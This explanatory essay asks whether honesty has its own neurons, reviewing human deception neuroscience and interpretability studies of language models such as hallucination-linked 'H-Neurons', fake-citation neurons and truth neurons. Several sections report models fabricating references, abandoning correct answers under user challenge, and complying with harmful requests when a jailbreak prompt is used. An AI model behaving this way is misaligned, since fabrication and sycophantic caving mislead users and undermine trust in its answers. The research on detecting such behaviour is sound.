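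The patients heard short stories and answered a question about each. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The patient is then asked where Tom thinks the jar is, which tests whether they can track his false belief. In another version, you open the jar but leave it where it was, so his belief is still true. In a control story, you take a picture of the jar, move the jar, and then say where it is in the picture. The picture is out of date, like Tom's false belief, but the question is not about anyone's belief.

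The activity of 42 neurons (20%) predicted whether the question concerned a belief or a physical fact such as the contents of the picture. The activity of 49 neurons (23%) predicted whether the other person's belief was true or false. A decoder that used all 49 was right on 78% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

Single cells did much worse. The paper graphs the average cell's accuracy on a scale that ends at about 60%. Weak cells can still form a good decoder together. If 49 cells are independent and equally informative, the group separates the two kinds of trial √49 = 7 times as well as one cell does, measured in standard deviations. Each cell then needs to be right only about 54% of the time for the group to reach 78%. Such a cell would be far less accurate than the Aniston cell, which had a perfect score. A typical session yielded only about 12 neurons, so the 49 were pooled from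 several patients.

Jamali and colleagues checked whether these neurons only registered that something had changed. A decoder trained on true and false beliefs scored 50% on the physical stories, no better than chance. They also recorded another 112 neurons while four more patients judged whether their own imagined beliefs were true or false. The beliefs had to be imagined because nobody can hold a belief while knowing that it is false. Thirty neurons distinguished true from false beliefs in other people, 31 did so for the patient's own beliefs, and ten did both.

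Jamali and colleagues describe the cells that track other people's beliefs and those that track one's own as largely distinct. But if the two properties were distributed independently among the 112 cells, about 30 × 31/112 = 8.3 cells would have both, close to the ten they found. The small overlap is therefore little evidence that the brain uses separate sets of cells for the two kinds of belief.

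These neurons may help a liar keep track of what the listener believes, but a teacher correcting a pupil's mistake has to keep track of that too. An honesty signal would have to reflect whether the patient's answer matched the patient's actual belief, and the two never conflicted in this experiment.

### Why a region that is active during lies is not a lie region

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons by a second or two. In a typical deception experiment, people in the scanner answer some questions truthfully and others with lies, and researchers subtract the average "truth" image from the average "lie" image. Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, combined 45 such studies to find where their reported peaks of activity clustered. They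 found seven clusters, in the insula, supramarginal gyrus and medial frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain and in the left superior frontal gyrus.

The studies used different tasks. In at least 26, the experimenters told participants when to lie, so the participants did not decide for themselves whether to be dishonest. In some others, the participants did not lie at all. One study had them evaluate lies told by others, and another had them test conditional propositions, which is a logic problem.

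Even if every study of deception found the same active regions, the harder problem of showing that they are specific to lying would remain. Meier and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Christ and colleagues in which 10 of 13 deception-related regions were also associated with working memory, inhibiting a response or switching between tasks. A liar has to hold back the true answer and produce another one, which would explain why these regions become active, but they also become active when an honest person does something difficult.

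Suppose a brain region is active during 80% of lies and 40% of honest answers, and one statement in ten is a lie. In 100 statements, the region will be active for 8 lies and 36 honest answers, so only 18% of the statements that activate it are lies. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013) likewise argue, in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, that activity in a region that lying engages does not imply that the person is lying. This matters outside the laboratory because two companies launched in 2006 to sell fMRI lie detection, with claimed accuracy as high as 90%.

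They also report that the opposite subtraction, truth minus lie, usually shows no extra activity, and that most neuroscientists infer from this that lying takes extra effort. That may be true on average when experimenters order people to lie, but it looks less true when people choose for themselves. Shuster and Levy (2020), in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, had 28 people choose between honest messages and more profitable dishonest ones. Lies took 2.88 seconds on average and truths took 2.86. But people who lied often were slower when they told the truth, and people who were usually honest were slower when they lied (a correlation of −0.8). A detector that treats mental effort as a sign of lying could therefore mistake a habitual liar's truths for lies and lies for truths.

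### True messages meant to mislead

A general who tells the enemy where the attack will come, expecting them to think it is a trick, is trying to deceive them with a true statement. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, called this sophisticated deception and studied it with a game. They scanned 34 people and analysed data from 29. A sender saw how much money each of two options, red and blue, would pay each player. The sender sent the receiver a message saying which option would pay the receiver more, then predicted which one the receiver would pick. The receiver knew only the message.

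| Message | Sender expects the receiver to | Classification | Does the sender say what she believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | follow it | Plain truth | Yes |
| True | reject it | Sophisticated deception | Yes |
| False | follow it | Simple deception | No |
| False | reject it | Left out | No |

People showed more activity in the right temporoparietal junction, the cuneus and part of the frontal lobe when they meant to deceive, whether with a false message or a true one, than when they told a plain truth. Volz and colleagues conclude that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive even when the message is true.

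That result is evidence against a simple truth detector, but also against calling this network an honesty signal. The network is active in both simple deception, where the sender lies, and sophisticated deception, where the sender tells the truth expecting not to be believed. Only the second is honest in the strict sense. The network's activity seems to track either the intention to deceive or the extra thought about what the receiver will do. The game does not fully separate these two, because a sender who tells the truth and expects disbelief might merely be pessimistic about the receiver's trust. Volz and colleagues did not include false messages that the sender expects the receiver to reject, which would have helped to separate making a false assertion from trying to mislead.

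The temporoparietal junction is also active in many tasks that involve thinking about other minds. Shuster and Levy found it more active for truths than for lies, the reverse of what Volz and colleagues found. Shuster and Levy had changed the game so that a receiver who ignored the message would probably win nothing, which gave senders less reason to wonder whether the receiver would believe them. As the receiver's losses grew, activity there rose more in participants who cared more about those losses. A region that responds to thoughts about the other player could easily be more active for lies in one game and for truths in another.

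### Separating lies from selfishness

In most of these games, people lie to earn more money, so a decoder trained to detect lying could learn to detect greed instead. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested for this with two games that had identical payoffs. In both, a sender saw two options, such as $10 for the sender and $7 for the receiver or the other way round, and sent a message to a receiver who could not see the amounts. In the deception game, the sender said which option would earn the receiver more, so the selfish message was a lie. In the control game, the sender said only which option they wanted the receiver to choose, so they could be selfish without lying.

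Senders chose the selfish message 54.6% of the time when it was a lie and 61.9% of the time when it was not, so they did treat lying as something worse than selfishness. (The control is not perfectly clean. Lee and colleagues treat its messages as neither true nor false, but someone who claims to prefer the generous option may be misreporting a preference.)

They trained a decoder on brain images from 32 of the 33 people they analysed, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for everyone. The decoder distinguished a person's average image for lies from their average image for truths 78.8% of the time. The same decoder, without retraining, distinguished selfish choices from generous ones in the control game 69.7% of the time. The difference is three people out of 33, too few to show that the decoder worked better on lies. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from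 selfish choices that were not lies.

Lee and colleagues then removed the shared signal. Let b be the list of the decoder's weights, one for each small block of the brain image, and let C be the list of covariances between activity in each block and selfish choices in the control game. Their corrected weights are

b′ = b − λ × (C · b)/(C · C) × C,

where λ sets how much of the overlap to subtract. With λ = 1, b′ · C = 0, and the decoder's output no longer has any covariance with selfishness in the data used for the correction. Simply deleting the blocks most affected by selfishness worked badly, because the same blocks also carried information about lying.

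The corrected decoder still detected lies in single messages, with an AUROC of 0.560 compared with 0.566 before the correction. It could now also distinguish lies from selfish choices, with an AUROC of 0.533. This second result is the best evidence here for a signal that is not just self-interest, but the decoder did barely better than guessing. After the correction, the signal was no longer present in the left occipital pole, in the visual cortex, but remained in the superior frontal gyrus.

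Lee and colleagues caution that the brain activity that remained after the controls may not be unique to deception. For example, only the deception game required people to work out whether a message was true, which might engage extra reasoning. A control can remove only the confounds its designers thought of, and studies that probe language models have the same problem.

### Stimulation and cheating

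Scans cannot show whether any of this activity makes people more or less honest. In *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017) passed a weak current through the scalp to make neurons more excitable in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the side of the frontal lobe. The 145 participants reported their own die rolls, each of which had a 50% chance of winning 9 Swiss francs, and nobody could check an individual report.

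According to Chicago Booth Review's *Can Brain Stimulation Make Someone More Honest?* (2017), people in the control group, whose current stopped after a few seconds, reported winning 68% of their rolls, compared with 58% for those who received the full stimulation. Half of the rolls should win by chance, so if people lied only about losing rolls, false reports fell from about 18% of all rolls to about 8%. Chicago Booth Review puts lying at 37% of all responses in the control group and 15% with full stimulation, but those percentages fit the reported wins only as shares of losing rolls.

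Stimulation had a large effect on honesty, but the University of Zurich's *Brain stimulation influences honest behavior* reports no change in choices about risk, ambiguity or delayed rewards. It also reports that about 8% of participants cheated at every opportunity, and that stimulation did not reduce their number. In a follow-up with 156 people, stimulation did not reduce cheating when the money went to someone else. A general honesty mechanism should have worked there too, since the false report is the same whoever gets paid. Maréchal and colleagues instead suggest that the stimulated process resolves conflicts between honesty and self-interest. Cohn told PsyPost, in *Non-invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior*, that the region is most likely not the only one responsible for honest behaviour.

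Later and related experiments have had mixed results, and they are not direct replications because they use different tasks. *Perturbation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Makes Power Holders Less Resistant* (2022) supports a causal role for the same region in accepting bribes, but the stimulation also changed how much people cared about unequal payoffs. *Does Gender Make a Difference in Deception?* reports that stimulating this region affected honest choices overall (p = 0.038), but the effect did not differ significantly between trials where the players' interests conflicted and trials where they did not. That fits poorly with the idea that the region specifically resolves such conflicts.

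*Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, by contrast, describes earlier results from this kind of stimulation as contradictory and its effects on deception as negligible. But many of those experiments measured how quickly people could lie on instruction, and someone can become less willing to cheat without becoming slower at lying when told to.

Other regions seem to matter. In *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception*, 74% of stimulated participants deceived in one condition, compared with 94% of sham participants. In the other condition the figures were 77% and 94%, and the stimulation groups did not differ significantly. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen describe an experiment in which stimulating the anterior prefrontal cortex made people better at lying.

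### What scans cannot show about single cells

The evidence so far suggests that activity in several frontal and parietal regions predicts deception somewhat better than chance, and that stimulating at least one of them may reduce cheating for personal gain. It does not identify a region that responds only to honesty, or one that no other region could replace. Even if these scans had found such a region, they could not have shown whether honesty has a localist or a distributed code.

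Each block of brain in Volz and colleagues' images measured about 3.3 × 3.3 × 4 millimetres, enough to hold roughly a million neurons. Suppose that lying adds 50,000 spikes per second to one block. The scanner would give much the same reading whether ten thousand dedicated lie cells each added five spikes per second or all million cells each added 0.05. If half the cells fired more for lies and the other half fired more for truths, the total might not change, even though every cell carried information about whether the person was lying. A decoder like the one Lee and colleagues trained compares different blocks, so it cannot recover differences that average out within a block.

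Jamali and colleagues' decoder distinguished true from false beliefs on 72% of the trials that patients answered correctly but only 56% of those they got wrong, although the neurons' average activity did not differ between the two sets of trials. To look for an honesty code in single neurons, researchers would have to record them while people chose for themselves whether to lie. The experiment would also have to include true messages meant to mislead and false ones that the speaker expects nobody to believe.

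## The view that single neurons carry honesty

Researchers can record every neuron in a language model. Several teams have looked for the neurons involved in right and wrong answers, and each found a small set that seemed to matter. How to interpret those neurons depends partly on the older question of whether single neurons in an artificial network usually represent anything.

### Why a network might give things their own neurons

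Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist who defended grandmother cells in the brain, has also proposed a reason why a network would learn something like them. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the network has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. To hold a red circle and a blue square in memory at once, it must activate the neurons for red, blue, circle and square together. But a blue circle and a red square would activate the same four neurons, so the pattern is ambiguous. If each object has its own neuron, two active neurons identify the pair.

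Psychologists call this kind of blending the superposition catastrophe. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a network to hold several words at once, and it learned highly selective units. Bowers suggested in a University of Bristol news item that the cortex might learn selective codes for the same reason, which would help explain the cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston.

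The name is easy to confuse with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, with some interference between them.

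Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, labelled A to E in order. When only A is active, with strength 1, the projections are 1 onto A, 0.31 onto its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 onto C and D. A threshold of 0.4 removes everything except A. But when A and C are both active with strength 1, their sum points exactly at B, with length 0.62. The projections are then 0.62 onto B and 0.19 onto A and C, so only B passes the threshold, even though B is inactive.

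Superposition works as a way of storing features when few of them are active at once. When too many are active, they interfere with one another, which is called the superposition catastrophe. A signal for honesty would have to be active alongside features for the statement's subject, language and tone, among many others. If a model uses this signal often, interference would harm its performance, which is a reason to expect the signal to be represented separately from other features. It could still be separate without having its own neuron, because a direction at right angles to the other features also avoids interference.

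### The argument over neurons

If a network has many more features than neurons, most neurons must respond to several unrelated things. For years the evidence seemed to support this. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An automated survey in 2023 found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons and trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features.

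People seem to find learned features, which are combinations of neurons, easier to understand than single neurons, at least in image models. In *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin and colleagues compared the two in three experiments with 560 participants, using pictures that activate each. The advantage of learned features was especially clear in the deepest layers.

However, a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations, and the simplest is a rotated code like the one in the four-neuron example.

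*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata had helped to find the original examples of superposition and to run the 2023 survey. The essay attributes the messy late layers of the early image model to flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Those flaws could explain why Colin's participants had most trouble with neurons in deep layers, but testing this would require repeating the experiment on the improved network.

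Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since a neuron may do one thing when positive and another when negative. Cammarata presents this breakdown as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers "one thing". Plaut and McClelland raised the same problem about toast.

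Cammarata explains the remaining mixtures by saying that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons commonly grow like this, a neuron is likely to respond to a family of related things instead of a sharply defined category. That would be a problem for the view that a single neuron carries honesty, because a neuron that detects lying could easily also respond to honest mistakes, fiction and sarcasm, which are closely related to it.

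*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests whether a model relies on a few neurons at a time. The model studied was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) by only 2.9%.

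This shows that few neurons matter much on any one token, but different neurons matter on different tokens. It is good evidence for a sparse code, in which each neuron can still have several functions. Tigges and colleagues looked separately at how many functions neurons have, by tracing what drives each one and what later parts of the network do with its output. They found that most neurons have either one function or one that matters far more than the rest. Their written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easy. A neuron that responds to any talk of courtrooms would pass as a "perjury neuron" unless someone also tested it on passages about truthful witnesses.

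*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and Saint John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the name "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

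They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to that fact. This matters for honesty because a lie contradicts a belief. If each belief depends on many neurons, no single neuron can hold all the information needed to recognize lies, though one neuron could still carry the result of a comparison made by many others.

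Two other works support treating neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 458,752 neurons, but its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

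### Larger models use more neurons at once

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used it as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within it.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
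| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In all four families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed on each token grows about twentyfold, to 286,000. Larger models therefore use their neurons more sparsely, but someone who wants to check whether a model is lying by reading through its active neurons has far more of them to read.

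The study also found that the router may account for part of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens that reached them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens. The study did not repeat this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. But that model also has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

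Average loss can also hide effects on behavior as rare as lying. If a change doubled the loss on one token in a thousand and left the others alone, the average would rise by only 0.1%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same worry by listing texts to try next, including malicious prompts and nonsense.

These objections do not show that neurons are meaningless, and current evidence suggests that many have a describable function. It is therefore reasonable to look for a neuron whose function relates to honesty, but it is difficult to show that a particular neuron has that function.

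### How Gao and colleagues found H-Neurons

The best-known candidates are the "H-Neurons" that Gao and colleagues identified, where H stands for hallucination. They had each model answer every question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times with some randomness. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. Another model then marked which words in each response gave the answer, so that phrases like "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

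Next they measured how much each neuron contributed. If neuron j has activation a_j and output vector w_j, and h is the total output of its MLP block, the neuron's contribution score is

CETT_j = |a_j| × ‖w_j‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. A neuron with a large activation but a tiny output vector gets a low score, because it hardly affects the stream. They averaged the score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.

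The formula ignores the sign of the activation. If Cammarata is right that a neuron's positive and negative activations often have different functions, this score combines both functions into one number. The "John" neuron shows that the sign can matter, because it adds the name only when its activation is negative.

Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict hallucination from the scores of all the neurons. If x is the list of scores and θ the list of weights, the probe's estimate is

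P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)).

Only the answer tokens of wrong responses counted as positive examples. The answer tokens of correct responses and all other tokens in both kinds of response counted as negative, which made the probe less likely to choose neurons that are active whenever a model states a fact or writes fluently. Training minimized the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …), which drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

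They tried several penalty strengths and chose the one that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This procedure therefore favours neurons that can be suppressed with little loss of performance.

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on new questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would score 50%. They also trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. One test used questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

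| Model | Share of neurons selected | TriviaQA: random neurons | TriviaQA: H-Neurons | Invented things: random neurons | Invented things: H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
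| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The H-Neurons beat random neurons by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA, and by 7 to 17 points on biomedical questions and questions from web searches. This is impressive for so few neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about nine H-Neurons, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma has about 240, compared with the roughly 286,000 neurons it needs on each token.

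But the random neurons also did better than chance. In the largest Llama model, a random set of at most a few dozen neurons detected wrong answers 68% of the time. If so few random neurons carry that much information, a great many neurons must carry some of it, and the H-Neurons are the few that work best for detecting wrong answers.

Gao and colleagues describe the overall pattern as robust, and it is for five of the six models. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose H-Neurons scored 43.1% on invented things, worse than guessing and worse than random neurons. This exception deserves more attention because invented things are arguably the clearest case of a model making something up.

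### What an H-Neuron stands for

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. At 0 the neurons are off, at 1 they are normal, and at 3 they are three times as strong. The team then measured how often the model went along with four kinds of bad request:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats;
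- passages containing fabricated information, followed by questions about them;
- a challenge to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?");
- harmful questions, with a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training.

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests, by an average of about 3.0 points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. In the smallest model, strengthening the H-Neurons made it give in to challenges more often at first, then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that tripling an activation may push the network into states it does not normally reach.

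They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. If so, the neurons are not specific to honesty. A model that accurately explains how to build a weapon has complied with a harmful request, but it hasn't said anything it believes to be false. A model that answers from a fabricated passage may only be doing what the user asked. The challenge to a correct answer comes closest of the four tests to testing honesty, but a model that abandons its answer may have changed its mind.

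Over-compliance is one possible explanation, but some of these neurons may instead respond to unfamiliar names, because the questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten are probably about more obscure things than the ones it always gets right. Such neurons could not separate made-up answers from admissions of ignorance in the test on invented things, where every name is unfamiliar. This would explain the failure of Llama 3.1 8B, but not the success of the other five models. Their success may instead reflect the different words used in made-up answers and admissions of ignorance, which would make the two easier to tell apart. Even random neurons in Mistral 7B reached 80.9% on that test.

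Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a comparison for detection, but they don't report a similar control for the scaling experiment. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the extra compliance comes from these particular neurons and how much from disturbing any neurons that are active during answers.

Their evidence about the neurons' origin also casts doubt on the label "compliance". Probes trained on the chat models still detected wrong answers in the corresponding base models, which had learned only to predict text. Training the models to follow instructions changed the H-Neurons less than most other neurons. A base model has had no training in pleasing users, so "compliance" is a strange name for what the neurons do there. "Continuing with something plausible when the facts are missing" would fit better, and it is close to how Gao and colleagues explain the origin of hallucination.

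The experiment did not include lies. Under the MASK benchmark's standard, a lie must contradict what the model believes. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times without pressure counts as believing it, so it is honestly mistaken. If it gives ten different wrong answers, it has no belief to contradict.

### Why a sparse probe picks arbitrary neurons

There is a further problem with treating the selected neurons as the location of anything, and it comes from the L1 penalty. Imagine two neurons whose scores are always identical, x₁ = x₂. The probe's prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 1, the probe can reach it in several ways:

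| Weights | Prediction uses | L1 penalty: \|θ₁\| + \|θ₂\| | L2 penalty: θ₁² + θ₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | first neuron only | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | second neuron only | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | both equally | 1 | ½ |

The L1 penalty is the same in all three rows, so it doesn't favor either neuron alone or both together. In real data the neurons are not quite identical, and the one that happens to fit the training examples slightly better tends to get all the weight. With a different sample of questions, that could easily be the other neuron. An L2 penalty, which squares the weights, is smaller when the neurons share the weight, so it spreads the weight over the whole group.

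This can be misleading, as the distributed code from the four-neuron example shows. Truth t appears in every neuron as t/2. The weights (½, ½, ½, ½) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both recover t perfectly, and both have an L1 norm of 2. A researcher who got the second set would report a single truth neuron, even though all four neurons carry t equally.

The penalty also drops neurons that each carry a little separate information if including them improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty. A sparse probe therefore returns a short list of neurons whether or not the network's own code is sparse. The short list of H-Neurons shows that a few neurons are enough for prediction, which is useful for building a detector that needs little compute, but it is much weaker evidence of how many neurons the model uses.

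### Repeating the search

Cavus and colleagues checked whether this had happened with H-Neurons. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, using questions from TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, whose questions come from the web.

The detection result replicated. In Gemma, four to nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma did slightly worse on all three. Cavus and colleagues say that their margins exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the margins are not comparable. Cavus and colleagues measure how far the AUROC exceeds 0.5, while Gao and colleagues measure how far accuracy exceeds that of probes on random neurons.

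They then ran three checks on the selection. First, they looked for neurons outside the selected set that correlate closely with those inside it. Second, they drew five new training samples from the same data, repeated the search on each, and measured the overlap between the resulting sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. Third, they trained a probe with an L2 penalty and checked whether its highest-ranked neurons were the ones already selected.

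| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 outside the set | Average overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about six neurons, so about four in ten of the "hallucination neurons" change with the sample, even with the same model and pool of questions. A probe that spreads weight across correlated neurons ranks mostly different neurons at the top, as the last column shows. Together with the correlations, this is what we would expect if the L1 probe were selecting representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons.

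The selected neurons also differed between question sets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. Four is still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of ten and eight neurons from 348,160 would share about 0.0002 on average. One neuron in layer 16 also appeared in MedGemma's BioASQ set, which makes it the best candidate for a neuron with a more general role. Cavus and colleagues did not test the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

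A probe trained to detect wrong answers on NQ-Open questions scored 0.809 on BioASQ questions, even though the searches on the two datasets found no neurons in common. Two separate groups of neurons must therefore carry much of the same information. The BioASQ probe did much worse on NQ-Open, scoring 0.646. So the information is partly general and partly specific to a kind of question, and neither part belongs to a unique set of neurons.

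Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect answers, using 500 questions and five random seeds. They used random neurons from the same layers as a control.

| Accuracy of answers | Unchanged | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma on TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma on BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They conclude that random neurons do not reproduce the effect, but the TriviaQA result is less clear. Switching off the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4, more than half as much. The difference is one point, or five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the H-Neurons lowered it. The significance tests compare switching off the H-Neurons with leaving the model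 unchanged, not with switching off random neurons, so they don't establish whether the H-Neurons' effect differs from that of random ones.

It is also strange that switching off neurons named after hallucination made the answers worse. This might still fit the compliance account. Cavus and colleagues counted every refusal as incorrect, so if a model without its H-Neurons admits more often that it doesn't know, it loses accuracy whenever it gives up a guess that would have been right. That model would arguably be more honest. But doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, which suggests that disturbing them in either direction does some harm. Choosing between these explanations would require counting refusals and wrong answers separately.

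### Neurons behind fake citations

Arbitrary selection is partly a flaw of the method, so a better method might find more stable neurons. Chen, Quan and colleagues used such a method in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026). They had Qwen2.5-32B write academic references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Their probe combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty so that correlated neurons could share weight. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons selected in more than 60% of them. No neuron met this threshold when they shuffled the labels.

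This left between 30 neurons (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles), out of about 1.77 million. Neurons that keep reappearing across random halves of the data are unlikely to be artifacts of one particular split, so this is better evidence of stability than a single L1 fit.

However, the neurons don't add up to a general signal for fabrication. Linear probes on the model's internal states detected false information well when trained and tested on the same field, with AUROCs from 0.812 to 0.922, but scored between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance, when tested on a different field. Part of this drop may be due to differences between tokens, since a probe trained only on the digits in years has never seen surnames. Still, a single neuron that stood for "I am making this up" should have helped with both.

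Chen and colleagues then switched off each set of neurons, or made it four times as strong, and checked new references.

| Neurons changed | Accuracy of that field, unchanged | Neurons off | Neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
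| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Strengthening the neurons reduced accuracy in every field, but so large a change can make a network fail in many ways. Quadrupling the strength of the title neurons badly damaged accuracy across all fields and left no author list correct. Switching neurons off is a better test of whether they cause fabrication, since random damage rarely improves accuracy. When each field's neurons were switched off, accuracy rose by more than six points for titles and authors, hardly changed for DOIs, and fell for years and venues. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, a better result than switching off the year neurons themselves.

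Each condition covers only about 100 references, so six points is about six references. In the random control, switching off a few dozen or a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million cut the accuracy of titles by 16 points, which is oddly large. Any small disturbance may lead the model to cite different papers, some of which it reproduces less accurately. If so, the accuracies vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to fabrication. The gains for titles and authors are promising but need to be tested on a larger sample.

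### Truth neurons

The searches so far chose neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They gave the model questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer labelled A and B. For each neuron, they estimated how much its activity raised the probability of the correct letter and subtracted how much it raised the probability of the wrong one.

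The estimate uses a method called integrated gradients. It moves a neuron's activation from a baseline value a₀ to its actual value a in small steps, here 20, and measures at each step how sensitive the probability f is to the neuron:

attribution = (a − a₀) × average of ∂f/∂a over the steps.

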